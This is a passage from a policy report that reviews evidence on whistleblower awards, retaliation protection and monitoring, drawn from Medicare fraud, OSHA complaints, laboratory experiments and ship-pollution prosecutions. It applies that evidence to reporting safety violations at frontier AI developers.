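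If the effect is real, it probably arises because, as Berger and Lee suggest, managers who fear a whistleblower tighten their internal controls to find and correct problems first. An AI developer might do the same with its compute records. The regulator would then receive no tip, even though the award had made one more likely.

### Deterred spending and recovered money

Medicare, the American health insurance programme for older and disabled people, keeps a record of every bill it pays. In *Can Whistleblowers Root Out Public Expenditure Fraud?*, Leder-Luis (2023) used these records to estimate how much fraudulent billing stopped after whistleblowers sued. He measured the fall in the type of billing that the whistleblower identified, which he calls specific deterrence, but not any fall in other types of fraud, which he calls general deterrence.

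He chose four groups of successful suits, each with settlements of more than $100 million. To estimate what Medicare would have spent without them, he built synthetic controls by combining other types of payment or other hospitals whose spending had followed a similar path before the suit. Spending on a suspect treatment often rises unusually fast, so he also allowed comparisons from different years. For example, he could compare a treatment whose costs were rising now with one whose costs had risen in the same way three years earlier. The deterred spending is the difference between predicted and actual spending over five years, discounted at 10% a year.

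| Alleged fraud | Money recovered | Spending deterred | Deterred per dollar recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflated payments for very costly patients | $923 million | $17.5 billion | $18.92 |
| Botox for unapproved uses | $600 million | −$42 million | −$0.07 |
| Spine surgery with unnecessary hospital stays | $214 million | $281 million | $1.31 |
| Other unnecessary hospital admissions | $172 million | $1.2 billion | $7.09 |
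| Total | $1.91 billion | $18.9 billion | $9.90 |

The total suggests that whistleblowers saved Medicare about ten times as much as the government recovered, but over 90% of the saving comes from the first row. For the other three groups together, deterrence saved about $1.46 billion and the government recovered $987 million, a ratio of 1.5. Botox had a slightly negative result, possibly because regulators approved it for migraines about two months after the settlement, so doctors could legally continue the treatment.

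The estimate in the first row also depends heavily on what would have happened without the suits. Payments for very costly patients had reached about $500 million a month, and the synthetic control assumes that they would have kept rising. If spending in all four groups had instead stayed level, the total saving would be $5.6 billion, the lowest estimate but still nearly three times the amount recovered. If it had followed its earlier trend in a straight line, the saving would be $13.7 billion. In 2004 Medicare stopped using the payment formula that the hospitals had allegedly exploited, so the rule change may also explain some of the fall.

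These were also among the biggest successes of the False Claims Act. Only about 36% of healthcare whistleblower suits recover any money, and Leder-Luis does not estimate how much fraud there would be without the Act. But he puts the government's costs for healthcare whistleblower suits in 2018 at no more than $108.5 million, so the programme could afford many unsuccessful suits.

More recent work supports the estimate in the last row of the table, using a different method. Howard and Leder-Luis (2026), in *Reducing Waste through Anti-Fraud Enforcement*, used Medicare claims from 2005 to 2019 to study suits over unnecessary admissions from emergency departments. The government and whistleblowers did not sue every hospital at once, so the study could compare hospitals that had already faced a suit with those that had not. Admission rates fell by 3.6 percentage points with no increase in deaths,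 and Medicare saved $1.3 billion over five years. The study covers the same kind of fraud as the earlier estimate, so it doesn't show that the much larger figure in the first row is right.

The results also show a flaw in how the Act calculates awards. A whistleblower receives a share of the money recovered for past fraud, but nothing for the fraud that the suit prevents. If a hospital overbills by $1 million a month, someone who sues after two months can claim a share based on $2 million of losses, while someone who waits two years can claim a share based on $24 million. The Act discourages waiting by favouring the first person to file, but a sole witness has no rival. A similar formula for AI would pay least for the most useful tips, which arrive before an untested model goes into wide use.

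### Job loss and the decision to report

In the economic models, an insider is more likely to report if retaliation would cost them less. Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2020) tested this using large increases in unemployment benefits, which make dismissal less costly but are not directly related to workplace safety.

When unemployment benefits rose, employees sent more safety complaints to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the American workplace safety regulator. OSHA also found more violations and imposed more penalties, so at least some of the extra complaints were valid. The effect was concentrated in companies where retaliation was more likely, such as those with poor employee relations and weak internal controls. This suggests that fear of dismissal had been keeping people quiet. However, governments may raise benefits when jobs are scarce, and hard times can themselves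 affect both workplace safety and complaints.

*When Labor Enforcement and Immigration Enforcement Collide* examines the opposite change, an increase in fear, and concludes that deterring workers from complaining makes workplaces less safe. Together with the benefits study, this suggests that complaints discourage employers from committing violations as well as revealing the ones that occur.

OSHA is a useful comparison for AI because its rules protect safety, not public money, and its staff can enter the workplaces they regulate. Even so, employees trigger more than half of its inspections, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Racial Disparities Affect the Processing of Whistleblower Complaints* (2025). But workers who report a dangerous machine may be protecting themselves, while an engineer who reports a skipped weapons test gets no such direct benefit.

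The fear of retaliation appears well founded. Dey and colleagues read the court documents of 897 employees who had complained inside their company before suing. About 37% said that the company fired them, and only about 20% described no retaliation. The retaliation rate is far higher than the 21% in the workplace survey that Chassang and Padró i Miquel cite, but people whose employers treat them well have less reason to sue, and the court figures come from the whistleblowers' own allegations.

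Dey and colleagues estimate that these whistleblowers later earned up to $6,500 a year less than similar colleagues, while their expected award was about $140,000:

18.5% chance of a settlement × $3.8 million average settlement × 20% share ≈ $140,000

The income loss may be larger than estimated, because the figures are median incomes for the neighbourhoods where people lived. A whistleblower who lost half their pay but stayed in the same house would appear to have lost nothing. The expected award also averages over a wide range of outcomes. Most suits bring nothing, and in Leder-Luis's data on successful healthcare suits, the median award was $250,000 while the mean was $3.8 million. Successful whistleblowers waited an average of about four years for their money.

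Lower retaliation costs would not help employees who don't know where to report. Heese and Leonelli (2025) point out in *The Effects of Regulators Press Releases on Employee Whistleblowing* that many employees have never heard of the regulator's whistleblower programme or doubt that it would investigate.

### Accused companies after an allegation

In *The Deterrent Effect of Employee Whistleblowing on Firms' Financial Misreporting*, Wilde studied 317 public companies whose employees had filed retaliation complaints with OSHA between 2003 and 2010. After the allegations, these companies misreported their finances less and became less aggressive in avoiding tax, compared with similar companies. The improvement lasted for at least two years after the year of the allegation.

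This design is weaker than the others because employees do not make allegations at random. If they tend to complain when misconduct is unusually bad, misconduct would probably have declined somewhat even without the complaint. Wilde also had to leave out whistleblowers who did not file a retaliation complaint, as POGO's *Whistleblowing Linked to Decrease in Financial Misconduct* notes. His result therefore applies to companies where a dispute had already reached a federal agency, and managers there may have expected officials to be watching.

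Whistleblowers may also affect the punishment. Dey and colleagues report that *Whistleblowers and outcomes of financial misrepresentation enforcement actions* (Call, Martin, Sharp and Wilde, 2018) found higher penalties for companies and longer prison sentences for executives in cases involving whistleblowers. This could be because inside evidence can help prosecutors prove what an executive knew. But whistleblowers may also be more likely to report the worst frauds, which would be punished more heavily anyway.

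Investors react to allegations before any penalty is imposed. *Whistle Blowing Target Firm Characteristics and Economic Consequences* found that share prices fell by an average of 2.8%, relative to the market, in the five days around a public allegation. For allegations of manipulated earnings, the fall was 7.3%. An AI engineer with the $2 million of equity in the earlier example would lose $56,000 from the average fall or $146,000 from the larger one, much less than the $400,000 from a 20% fall. The share price could fall further at a company whose value depended on a single frontier model, particularly if the regulator might stop it from using that model.

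### Internal hotlines

Many companies run hotlines through which staff can report problems without going to a regulator. Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, obtained nearly two million reports from more than 1,000 listed American companies through NAVEX Global, which sells reporting systems.

Stubben and Welch found that companies with more active hotlines had fewer problems later, including fewer lawsuits and smaller settlements. Internal Auditor's *Whistleblower Hotlines a Clear Return on Investment* adds that higher reporting volumes were associated with fewer and lower government fines. A large number of reports may therefore not be a sign of widespread misconduct, though managers might take it as one.

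As with tips to a regulator, the number of internal reports depends partly on how willing staff are to speak. Suppose two companies each have ten problems, and managers fix every problem that employees report. If employees report eight at the first company and two at the second, the first has two problems left that could end in court and the second has eight. Stubben and Welch (2018), in *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements*, compare a busy hotline to a family in which a teenager brings problems to the dinner table.

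Stubben and Welch's study is not a natural experiment, because no outside event decided which companies had active hotlines. They found less active use at companies with weak governance and weak internal controls, which would probably face more lawsuits with or without a hotline. Good management could explain both more reports and fewer lawsuits. Encouraging employees to phone a hotline that managers ignore might achieve very little.

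Dey and colleagues found that among employees who complained internally before suing, 60% said that the company ignored them, 10% described a cover-up and only 6% an internal investigation. Employees mostly reported to their direct supervisor or to top management, and hotlines accounted for just 2–4% of internal reports. Successful hotline reports may be missing from these data, because a person whose employer fixes the problem has no reason to sue. But Dey and colleagues also cite Soltes, who checked hotlines at 250 companies and found obstacles at 20% of them, including wrong phone numbers and broken websites.

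At an AI developer, an internal channel would be most useful against mistakes and violations by middle managers, but would do little about a training run that the chief executive chose to hide.

### Applying the results to AI developers

Spagnolo and Nyreröd's *Financial Incentives for Whistleblowers* calls the evidence on American reward programmes "rather encouraging". That seems fair for accounting fraud and fraud against the government, but the results are harder to apply to a handful of AI companies.

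The effect on reporting was modest. Dey and colleagues found a 6.9% increase in suits. If the 2% reporting probability from the earlier example rose by the same proportion, the chance of at least one report would rise from 55% to 58% with 40 witnesses, and from 5.9% to 6.3% with three. A larger award might do more, but a regulator would not know what reporting probability it was starting from, because none of these studies shows how likely an AI employee is to report now.

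Pay is another difference. About 59% of the employee suits that Dey and colleagues studied came from rank-and-file staff and 4% from upper management. An expected award of $140,000 is nearly three years' pay for a typical American employee, but only 7% of the engineer's $2 million in equity. Dey and colleagues doubt that the awards are large enough to persuade senior managers. Unemployment benefits of $600 a week for 26 weeks would matter even less, because they total $15,600, or under 1% of the equity. The OSHA results still suggest that reducing the cost of retaliation can work, but for AI staff the protection would have to cover lost equity.

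Awards under the False Claims Act are based on the money the government has lost. Nobody can calculate an equivalent loss for a skipped safety test that has not yet hurt anyone, so an AI law would have to base awards on a fixed penalty or on the developer's turnover. The Seventh Circuit's ruling suggests that this is possible, since it let whistleblowers share in penalties far above the damages. However, Dey and colleagues do not report the ruling's effect separately. A fixed penalty would also remove whistleblowers' incentive to wait while losses grow.

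Researchers would struggle to tell whether a whistleblower award worked. Suppose there are five frontier developers, each with a 20% chance of a known violation in a given year. The chance of a year with no cases is 33%. If a new award halved each developer's risk to 10%, that chance would rise to 59%, so one year without cases would be weak evidence that the award worked. The different starting dates of state AI laws are unlikely to help, because the same few companies will fall under most of them, leaving no comparison group.

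Leder-Luis could measure deterrence because Medicare recorded spending whether or not anyone suspected fraud. He accepts that automated checks of those records could do some of the whistleblowers' work. Regulators have no comparable record of AI safety tests. They could start one by having evaluators check a random sample of tests at every developer each year, regardless of tips. If the proportion of missing tests fell after a whistleblower award was introduced, that would be some evidence of deterrence, though it would take years to accumulate with so few companies.

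## Laboratory experiments on reporting decisions

In a laboratory experiment, researchers can see every violation, including those that witnesses did not report, and can assign awards or protection at random. But the wrongdoing is artificial, and participants usually gain or lose only a few dollars by reporting it.

### Awards, fines and instructions

In *Whistleblowing*, Schmolke and Utikal (2016) put 505 students in Germany into groups of five and gave each person 100 points, worth €5. One member could take 40 points from another and split them equally with a third, leaving the remaining two unaffected. Three members learned of the choice: the other member who gained, the one who lost and one of the two unaffected. Each decided whether to spend 6 points to inform the fifth member, who could then deduct points from the wrongdoer. The instructions avoided words such as "misconduct".

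All the witnesses said in advance what they would do, and the experimenters carried out the decision of one randomly chosen witness, so nobody had a reason to wait for someone else to report. Some groups had no incentive to report, while others were instructed to report, were offered an award for reporting or faced a fine for staying silent.

| Incentive | All witnesses who reported | Those who gained | Those unaffected | Those who lost |
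|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 12% | 18% | 71% |
| Instruction to report | 55% | 47% | 41% | 76% |
| Award of 10 points | 77% | 44% | 88% | 100% |
| Award of 50 points | 89% | 78% | 94% | 94% |
| Fine of 10 points | 91% | 87% | 93% | 93% |
| Fine of 50 points | 94% | 94% | 89% | 100% |

Each figure in the last three columns comes from only 15 to 18 people, so small differences mean little. But paying people had a large effect, and even an instruction that carried no penalty raised reporting by 22 percentage points.

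AI staff who own equity are most like the witnesses who gained from the misconduct. The size of the award seemed to matter more to these witnesses than to the others, though the evidence is weak (p < 0.1). The witnesses who gained kept their extra 20 points after reporting, whereas an engineer's shares might lose value after a report. The experiment may therefore understate how large an award such an engineer would need.

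In Schmolke and Utikal's experiment, fines for staying silent worked slightly better than awards for reporting, but only because the experimenters knew who had stayed silent. A regulator that doesn't know about a training run can't fine the engineers who failed to report it. Schmolke and Utikal accept this limitation and consider awards the better option when misconduct is hidden.

A further experiment with 364 students varied how the misconduct affected the person receiving the report. Among witnesses who had lost points, 76% reported the misconduct if the recipient had also lost, but only 41% did so if the recipient had gained. They were right to doubt recipients who had gained, who deducted an average of 8 points from the wrongdoer, compared with 73 for those who had lost. An AI company's internal hotline has a similar weakness if the violation helped the company release a product sooner.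 Krügel and Uhl (2023), in *Internal whistleblowing systems without proper sanctions may backfire*, warn that such systems can do harm if companies don't properly punish misconduct.

Students playing for points may behave differently from employees. In *The incentives matrix*, Feldman and Lobel (2010) surveyed a representative panel of more than 2,000 employees. Participants imagined discovering fraud by their employer under different legal rules, including large and small awards, protection from retaliation, a duty to report and a fine for silence. According to Schmolke and Utikal, the rules made little difference to people who already felt strongly that they should report. People with weaker personal motives were most willing to report when the law offered a large award or threatened a fine.

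The overall differences between the rules were small, and nobody in the survey had to act on their answer. Participants predicted that they would report more often than other people would, which suggests that some overestimated their own willingness to report. Schmolke and Utikal also cite earlier research in which people's stated intention to report was only weakly related to whether they actually reported.

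### Public approval and visible harm

An insider may also care about what strangers will think. In *Motivating Whistleblowers*, Butler, Serra and Spagnolo (2020) tested this with 471 people at a Californian university. Some formed three-person "firms", each with a manager and two employees, while others played members of the public. The manager could "break the law" to double the firm's shared fund, which benefited the employees but cost each member of the public $1.

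An employee could pay $2.50 to report the manager, who would then pay a $7 penalty. The experimenters varied three conditions. Some employees received a $5 award for reporting, so reporting left them $2.50 better off. Some knew that the public could send them a smiling, neutral or frowning face. In some sessions the public knew that the manager's conduct cost them money, while in others only the firms knew.

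| Could the public see the harm? | Could the public send faces? | Reported without an award | Reported with an award |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 19% | 59% |
| No | Yes | 9% | 40% |
| Yes | No | 23% | 21% |
| Yes | Yes | 18% | 57% |

Awards raised reporting by 31 to 40 percentage points in three of the four situations. The exception was the situation in which the public could see the harm but could not respond. That result is based on only 46 employees, with five reporting in each condition.

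When the public didn't know about the harm, the prospect of being judged reduced reporting by about 16 percentage points in an analysis of all conditions combined. Employees may have expected the public to see them as disloyal. If so, they were too pessimistic, because more than 70% of the public's responses in those sessions were smiling faces.

A skipped safety test that has not yet hurt anyone is closer to the hidden-harm condition. The experiment suggests that confidentiality could help in such a case, even if most people would approve of the report. When the public knew about the harm and the employee could win an award, the prospect of judgment instead raised reporting from 21% to 57%.

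### Can payment weaken moral motives?

Psychologists use the term "crowding out" for the idea that paying people for a good deed can weaken their moral reasons for doing it. In the reporting condition used earlier, qA + M > rL, an award raises A but might lower M. Suppose reporting has an expected cost of $900 and an employee values exposing the violation at $1,000, so the employee reports without an award. If a guaranteed $100 award makes reporting feel mercenary and reduces that moral value to $700, the total is $800 and the employee stays silent. If the moral value stays at $700, a $500 award would bring the total to $1,200 and the employee would report. A small award can therefore lead to less reporting than either a large one or none.

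Schmolke and Utikal found no sign of this. Their smaller award left a witness only €0.20 better off after the cost of reporting, yet it more than doubled the reporting rate. They did not test an award smaller than the cost, and they acknowledge that such an award might have backfired.

Butler and colleagues looked for a different form of crowding out, in which people expect the public to think less of a whistleblower who takes money, but found none. The public sent no frowning faces to whistleblowers who received awards, and when the harm was visible, the share of smiling faces rose from 39% without an award to 63% with one. They suggest that crowding out could explain why awards failed when the public knew of the harm but could not respond. Employees in that situation may have had stronger moral reasons to report, which the money then weakened. Butler and colleagues did not design the experiment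 to test this explanation.

Feldman and Lobel conclude that monetary awards sometimes lead to less reporting. The experiment in *Hijacking the Moral Imperative* also found that, in certain contexts, an incentive programme discouraged reporting compared with having no programme.

In a field experiment described in *Reporting Peers' Wrongdoing*, Fiorin asked employees of Afghanistan's education ministry to report confidentially on their colleagues' attendance. Some could earn money by reporting an absence, and some saw examples of the penalties that absent colleagues might face. Fiorin concludes that payment can backfire because people object to being paid for harming others. This objection may matter less when the person at fault is a chief executive than when it is a fellow engineer.

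Crowding out therefore seems to be a risk in some circumstances, but not a general result of paying whistleblowers. It is most plausible when people already have a strong moral reason to report and the award is too small to make up for losing it. Many insiders may well have such a reason. Chicago Booth's *Whistle-Blowers Act out of a Sense of Morality* describes an analysis of survey data from more than 42,000 US government employees, in which moral concerns predicted reporting better than fear of reprisal or satisfaction with workplace rewards.

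The rules for paying an award could create the same problem. The SEC pays only when penalties exceed $1 million. If California copied that rule for SB 53, a single violation could never qualify, because the maximum penalty is exactly $1 million. Employees would hear about an award programme that could pay them only if the state proved several violations.

Rewards that don't benefit the whistleblower financially, such as donations, might reduce the risk. Kelly, Lennard and Tian found that these "prosocial" rewards increased the likelihood of reporting and motivated people no less than cash did. However, a donation would not replace an engineer's lost equity.

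### Protection and meritless reports

Protecting whistleblowers from dismissal should make more of them come forward, but it also gives employees who expect to lose their jobs a reason to make false accusations. Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider (2020), in *Whistleblower Protection*, studied both effects with 648 people at the University of Hamburg, 240 of whom were in the main comparison.

Participants played 30 rounds in groups of four: an employer, an employee, a prosecutor and a bystander who lost money if the employer broke a rule. The employee knew whether the employer had broken a rule and could ask the prosecutor to investigate. The prosecutor saw only the request and decided whether to pay for an investigation. Finally, the employer could dismiss the employee, who would lose that round's wage of 40 points (about €2.70).

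On average, half of the employees were less productive than an available replacement, so employers had a financial reason to dismiss them. The others were more productive. In the protected version, an employer could not dismiss anyone who had sent a report, even if the report was false.

| Employee and employer | Reported without protection | Reported with protection |
|---|---|---|
| Less productive employee, employer broke the rule | 76% | 97% |
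| More productive employee, employer broke the rule | 64% | 89% |
| Less productive employee, employer did nothing wrong | 23% | 81% |
| More productive employee, employer did nothing wrong | 14% | 38% |

Protection increased true reports by about a third, but it roughly tripled meritless ones. Less productive employees had a clear motive, because employers dismissed 88% of those who stayed silent and could not dismiss those who reported. The rise among productive employees is harder to explain, because employers almost never dismissed them when they stayed silent.

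Protection also made a report weaker evidence that the employer had broken the rule. If half of employers broke the rule and employees were split evenly between the two types, 79% of reports would be true without protection and 61% with it, at the rates in the table. If only one employer in ten broke the rule, the figures would be 30% and 15%.

In Mechtenberg and colleagues' experiment, protection produced more reports but, contrary to their predictions, did not lead prosecutors to detect more violations or deter employers from committing them. Prosecutors became less willing to act on reports, which reduced the benefit of the additional reports. Further versions of the experiment showed that meritless claims could not fully explain this reluctance.

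The experiment probably overstates how many meritless reports real protection would produce. Any report in the experiment brought protection automatically, while real laws often require the whistleblower to reasonably believe that something is wrong. The experiment also had no penalty for false reports.

It nevertheless shows why employees might want protection. Without protection, employers dismissed 30% of the productive employees who had reported, compared with 1% of those who had not. A replacement was worth 10 points less to the employer, so these employers gave up points to punish a whistleblower.

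### Comparing the laboratory with an AI company

Awards have much larger effects in the laboratory than the 6.9% increase in qui tam suits that Dey and colleagues found. This may be partly because the experiments compare an award with no award, while the court rulings that Dey and colleagues studied increased existing awards. When Schmolke and Utikal increased an existing award fivefold, reporting rose only from 77% to 89%, a difference that could be due to chance.

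Unlike qui tam awards, laboratory awards are also certain, and participants receive them within an hour or two. Even so, both the field and the laboratory evidence broadly indicate that money can encourage reporting.

Regulators cannot use the reporting rates from these experiments to estimate how likely an AI employee is to report. If ten witnesses each independently had the 33% chance of reporting that Schmolke and Utikal found without incentives, at least one would report 98% of hidden violations. But participants in that experiment paid only €0.30 to report and remained anonymous, whereas an engineer could lose $2 million in equity. People may take risks with small sums that they would not take with their savings, so behaviour might change even if the awards and losses were both multiplied by a million.

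The laboratory setting also leaves out lasting harm to a career. In the Hamburg experiment, a dismissed employee lost one round's wage and joined a new group in the next round. An AI researcher has only a few frontier developers to choose from, and a reputation as a whistleblower could follow the researcher to every one.

Butler and colleagues tried to reproduce the effect of friendships, which is hard to do in a session lasting an hour or two. The members of each firm first solved arithmetic problems together, and each correct answer earned money for the whole team. Employees whose teammates had contributed more to their earnings were less willing to report the manager later. If a few minutes of arithmetic can create such loyalty, several years of working together could have a much stronger effect.

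Belief in an employer's mission may be the hardest influence to test. Schmolke and Utikal review earlier research in which people were more willing to report after researchers encouraged them to value fairness over loyalty. An engineer at an AI company might not see those values as opposed. Someone who believes their employer is the most careful developer could conclude that reporting a skipped test would help a less careful rival. That person might stay silent for what seem to be moral reasons, and an award would do little to change their mind.

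## Crew awards for secret ship pollution

Since the end of 1988, American courts have been able to award money to people who report illegal pollution from ships, including crew members. These cases resemble a hidden training run more than cases about hospital billing or company accounts do. The offence happens out of sight, only a few people in the engine room may know about it, and the ship's officers then show officials a false record. Crew members who report it can also win a large sum or lose their careers, and no laboratory experiment can reproduce those stakes.

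### From the engine room to the port

Oil, water and detergents from a ship's engine room collect in the bilge, the bottom of the hull. A merchant ship can produce several tons of this oily water a day. Under MARPOL, the main international convention on pollution from ships, the crew may pump it into the sea only after running it through an oily water separator until it contains no more than 15 parts of oil per million. They must burn the remaining sludge or unload it in port. *Cargo ships dumping oil into the sea go unpunished* (Bernhard, Bayer and Werkhäuser, 2022) reports that compliance can cost a ship more than $200,000 a year.

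The United States enforces the convention through the Act to Prevent Pollution from Ships, which Congress passed in 1980. A typical offence has four steps:

1. Engineers bypass the separator. The traditional tool is a "magic pipe", a detachable pipe that sends waste straight overboard and that the crew can hide before an inspection. Seafarers who spoke to Bernhard and colleagues described a portable pump that takes five minutes to assemble. It usually moves the waste into the sewage tank, which ships may empty untreated on the high seas.
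2. The chief engineer leaves the discharge out of the Oil Record Book, in which the crew must log every transfer and disposal of oily waste.
3. The ship enters an American port.
4. The crew presents the book to the Coast Guard as a true record.

The United States usually brings charges for showing false paperwork to an American inspector, because dumping in international waters is outside American jurisdiction, as the Center for Public Integrity explains. Prosecutors still need evidence of the dumping to show that the paperwork is false.

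The U.S. Code's *Penalties for violations* section makes a knowing violation a felony and lets the court pay up to half the fine to "the person giving information leading to conviction". Congress added this award in 1987. Informants have no right to it, since the court decides whether to pay. Civil penalties can fund a similar award, but they are much smaller, at up to $25,000 per violation and $5,000 per false statement.

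The government can also take legal action against the ship itself and refuse to let it leave port until someone posts a bond. This keeps a foreign shipowner from avoiding the penalty by sailing away.

### The P/S Dream

In January 2023, the tanker P/S Dream was heading for New Orleans with oily engine-room waste in a tank on its deck, where an earlier crew had improperly put it. The captain told the crew to empty the tank into the sea and then wash it out with soap. They put a portable pump inside, attached a long hose and spent three days pumping. The officers left the discharge out of the Oil Record Book. Managers ashore knew about the waste, and the captain told them he had dumped it.

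On 11 January, a crew member contacted the Coast Guard in New Orleans and sent a video of oil trailing behind the tanker, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Companies that Own and Operate Oil Tanker Plead Guilty to Environmental Crimes*. When the tanker arrived two weeks later, a second crew member came forward with a recording of an officer discussing the discharge.

The evidence covered each part of the offence. The video showed that oil had left the ship, the book showed that the crew had concealed it, and the recording helped show that an officer knew. An inspector with only the book would have had no reason to doubt it.

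Two related companies pleaded guilty in May 2024. The court ordered them to pay $2 million, including $500,000 for marine environmental projects, and sentenced the captain to eight months in prison, as the U.S. Department of Justice's *Shipping Companies Sentenced to $2M Criminal Penalty for Concealing Oil Discharge* reports. The court could give the whistleblowers up to $500,000. That was half of the fine under the Act but a quarter of the whole penalty, because the Act gives them no share of fines for other crimes, such as obstruction of justice.

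### How many prosecutions depend on crew members

Whistleblower Network News' *Whistleblower Detection Credited in 76% of Last 100 APPS Cases* (2018) credits whistleblowers with 76 of 100 prosecutions under the Act between 1993 and 2017, based on federal court records. Courts paid 205 people (206 in one version of the count) about $33 million, an average of roughly $161,000 each. About 70% of the cases came from informants from countries outside the United States, such as the Philippines, Greece and Venezuela.

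The average award was 28.8% of the money the government collected, according to the National Whistleblower Center's *What is the Act to Prevent Pollution from Ships?*. Yet the $33 million in total awards is about 12% of the $270 million in total penalties. Both figures could be right if 28.8% is the average of the percentages awarded in each case, because a few very large penalties with proportionally small awards would lower the overall share more than that average.

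Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto, a law firm that specialises in whistleblower cases, made the count, and the National Whistleblower Center is an advocacy group, so both have an interest in a high figure. The word "credited" also covers different kinds of help. In one case, prosecutors said six crew members had prompted the investigation, helped to secure evidence and encouraged other witnesses to cooperate. In another, they said the government was "unlikely to learn" of the crime without the informant. Prosecutors made the first statement in a request for awards, where they had reason to emphasise the informants' contributions.

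Maritime Professional's *Whistleblower Awards* (2012) cites a lower figure from the Justice Department, which said that "over 50 percent" of prosecutions involving oily water separators arose from whistleblower reports. That is compatible with 76%, but it covers an earlier period and may count only cases that a whistleblower started. A cautious reading is that crew members started at least half of these prosecutions and perhaps three-quarters.

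Even half is far more than the 17% of corporate frauds that Dyck and colleagues credited to employees. One explanation is that ships at sea have few other observers. Analysts, short sellers and customers exposed many of the corporate frauds, but they can't see into a ship's engine room. Another is that the award is unusually generous. Employees exposed 41% of frauds in healthcare, where whistleblowers can also win awards. The ship cases don't show how much each explanation matters, because every prosecution counted came after Congress introduced the award.

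The 205 awards also suggest that informants often come forward in groups. If courts paid someone in each of the 76 cases, they paid an average of between two and three people per case. That is a large number for an engine-room crew, and it means prosecutors often had witnesses who could support one another. Some may have spoken only after a colleague did.

As with the corporate counts, the 76% is a share of known cases. John Cruden, a former senior environmental official at the Justice Department, told the Center for Public Integrity that prosecutors were probably seeing only "part of the iceberg". A hundred prosecutions over 25 years is about four a year.

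### Larger and more recent cases

In 2007, the tanker company Overseas Shipholding Group received a $37 million penalty, then the largest for deliberate pollution from ships. Twelve crew members received awards of $437,500 each. One had kept a secret journal inside another book. The company was sending an engineer home to the Philippines after he alleged wrongdoing, but a hotel night clerk helped him reach the Coast Guard.

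The case also shows a limit of self-reporting. Prosecutors said violations continued on some of the company's ships during the three-year investigation, including six ships where the company had already reported violations.

gCaptain's *Whistleblower in Record ‘Magic Pipe’ Pollution Case Gets $1 Million Payout* (2017) describes how a newly hired engineer photographed a magic pipe on the Caribbean Princess in 2013 and reported it to the British coastguard agency, which passed the evidence to American authorities. Princess Cruise Lines later agreed to a $40 million penalty, and the engineer was awarded $1 million, or 2.5% of it.

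The ship had been dumping waste through bypass equipment since 2005, and in eight years of port calls the authorities had not stopped it. When senior engineers suspected that someone had talked, they dismantled the pipe and told the crew to lie. Crew members did so when inspectors examined the ship in England and again in New York. During the discharge off England, engineers had also run clean seawater through the monitoring equipment to create a false digital record. An automatic log is only as reliable as the people who control its inputs, and the same is true of a developer's records of chip use.

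Crew reports are still important in recent cases. A crew member of the Gannet Bulker told the Coast Guard through social media about the dumping of some 10,000 gallons of oily water off New Orleans. The ship's manager was fined $1.75 million in October 2025, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. Eagle Ship Management, LLC, et al*. The chief engineer was sentenced to a year and a day, according to the department's *Ship Manager Pleads Guilty to Dumping Oily Waste into U.S. Waters*.

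An internal report of pollution on the Swift Winchester worked only for a time. The ship's operator, V.Ships Norway, received a $2 million fine in August 2025. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Shipping Company Fined $2M for Maritime Pollution Offense*, a junior crew member told a company superintendent that engineers were discharging oily waste through the sewage tank. The superintendent found what looked like oil in the tank, and the company dismissed the chief engineer. His replacement then had the crew clean an oily filter on deck, and the waste ran into the sea. A crew member handed over photographs and video during a Coast Guard examination.

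Some cases may need no informant. *MSC Shipmanagement Fined $1.75 Million Over Illegal Oily Waste Discharges* (Schuler, 2026) reports that the violations on the container ship MSC Samira III came to the authorities' attention after crew members showed the Coast Guard a false Oil Record Book on two visits to Philadelphia in January 2025. Schuler mentions no whistleblower, although one could have been left out of the public account. Engineers had first sent bilge water through the sewage system, then switched to running fresh water past the oil sensor while pumping bilge water overboard.

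Port inspections can also miss a great deal. In an earlier case described by the U.S. Department of Justice, a German company used false log books to hide nine months of discharges from the M/V Marguerita, even though the ship made regular port calls throughout.

### Europe's satellites

European governments rely more on monitoring the sea. Since 2007, the European Maritime Safety Agency has run CleanSeaNet, which uses radar satellites to look for oil slicks, even through cloud and at night. Experts review the images because algae can look like oil. They also compare each slick with ship-tracking data to identify a possible polluter. The agency then alerts the nearest member state, which decides whether to send a ship or aircraft to check.

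The European Court of Auditors' *EU actions tackling sea pollution by ships* (2025) examined what happened to the alerts from 2022 and 2023:

| Country | Alerts | Share that officials checked | Share of all alerts that officials confirmed as pollution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 131 | 90% | 31% |
| Denmark | 564 | 70% | 30% |
| France | 607 | 30% | 6% |
| Italy | 1,188 | 88% | 3% |
| EU total | 7,731 | 44% | 7% |

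Across the EU, officials confirmed about 540 alerts, or roughly 16% of those they checked. The other alerts were not necessarily false, because oil disperses and a slick becomes harder to confirm the longer it takes someone to reach it. Bernhard and colleagues found that officials verified only 1.5% of slicks within three hours in 2019. Slow checks may not fully explain the differences between countries, though, because some of the original alerts may have been algae or other natural features, and the figures don't show how many.

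The satellites also miss slicks because they pass over any given area for only part of the day. SkyTruth, an environmental group that analyses satellite images, adjusted the agency's data for gaps in satellite coverage and estimated that ships cause nearly 3,000 oil slicks a year in EU waters. SkyTruth's *Investigating the Overlooked Culture of Illegal Bilge Dumping in Europe’s Seas* compares this with the 32 slicks that European authorities reported in 2019, about 1% of the estimate. The estimate depends on assumptions about what happens when no satellite is overhead, and the images can't distinguish mineral oil from vegetable or fish oil.

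Finding a slick doesn't always identify the ship. Using SkyTruth's data, Bernhard and colleagues found more than 1,500 potential dumps around the world between July 2020 and December 2021, and matched about 180 (12%) to a vessel. Even then, a satellite image can't show who gave the order or what the chief engineer wrote in the oil record book.

European penalties are also often low. In Germany, a fine can be as little as €15,000 (about $16,600 at the time). If illegal dumping saves a ship $200,000 a year, that fine wouldn't deter its owner even if the authorities caught the ship every year. With an American penalty of $2 million, dumping stops being profitable once the annual chance of a penalty exceeds 10%. This calculation assumes dumping avoids the full cost of compliance and leaves out prison sentences and bans from American ports.

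Comparing Europe with the United States is therefore not a fair test of satellites against whistleblowers. Besides offering awards, the United States has larger penalties, and its prosecutors can use a false record book to punish dumping that happened anywhere in the world. Satellites are still useful, since official statistics show that illegal dumping in EU waters has fallen since CleanSeaNet began. But they have not removed the need for witnesses on board, and journalists who investigated the slicks still had to ask seafarers how the dumping worked.

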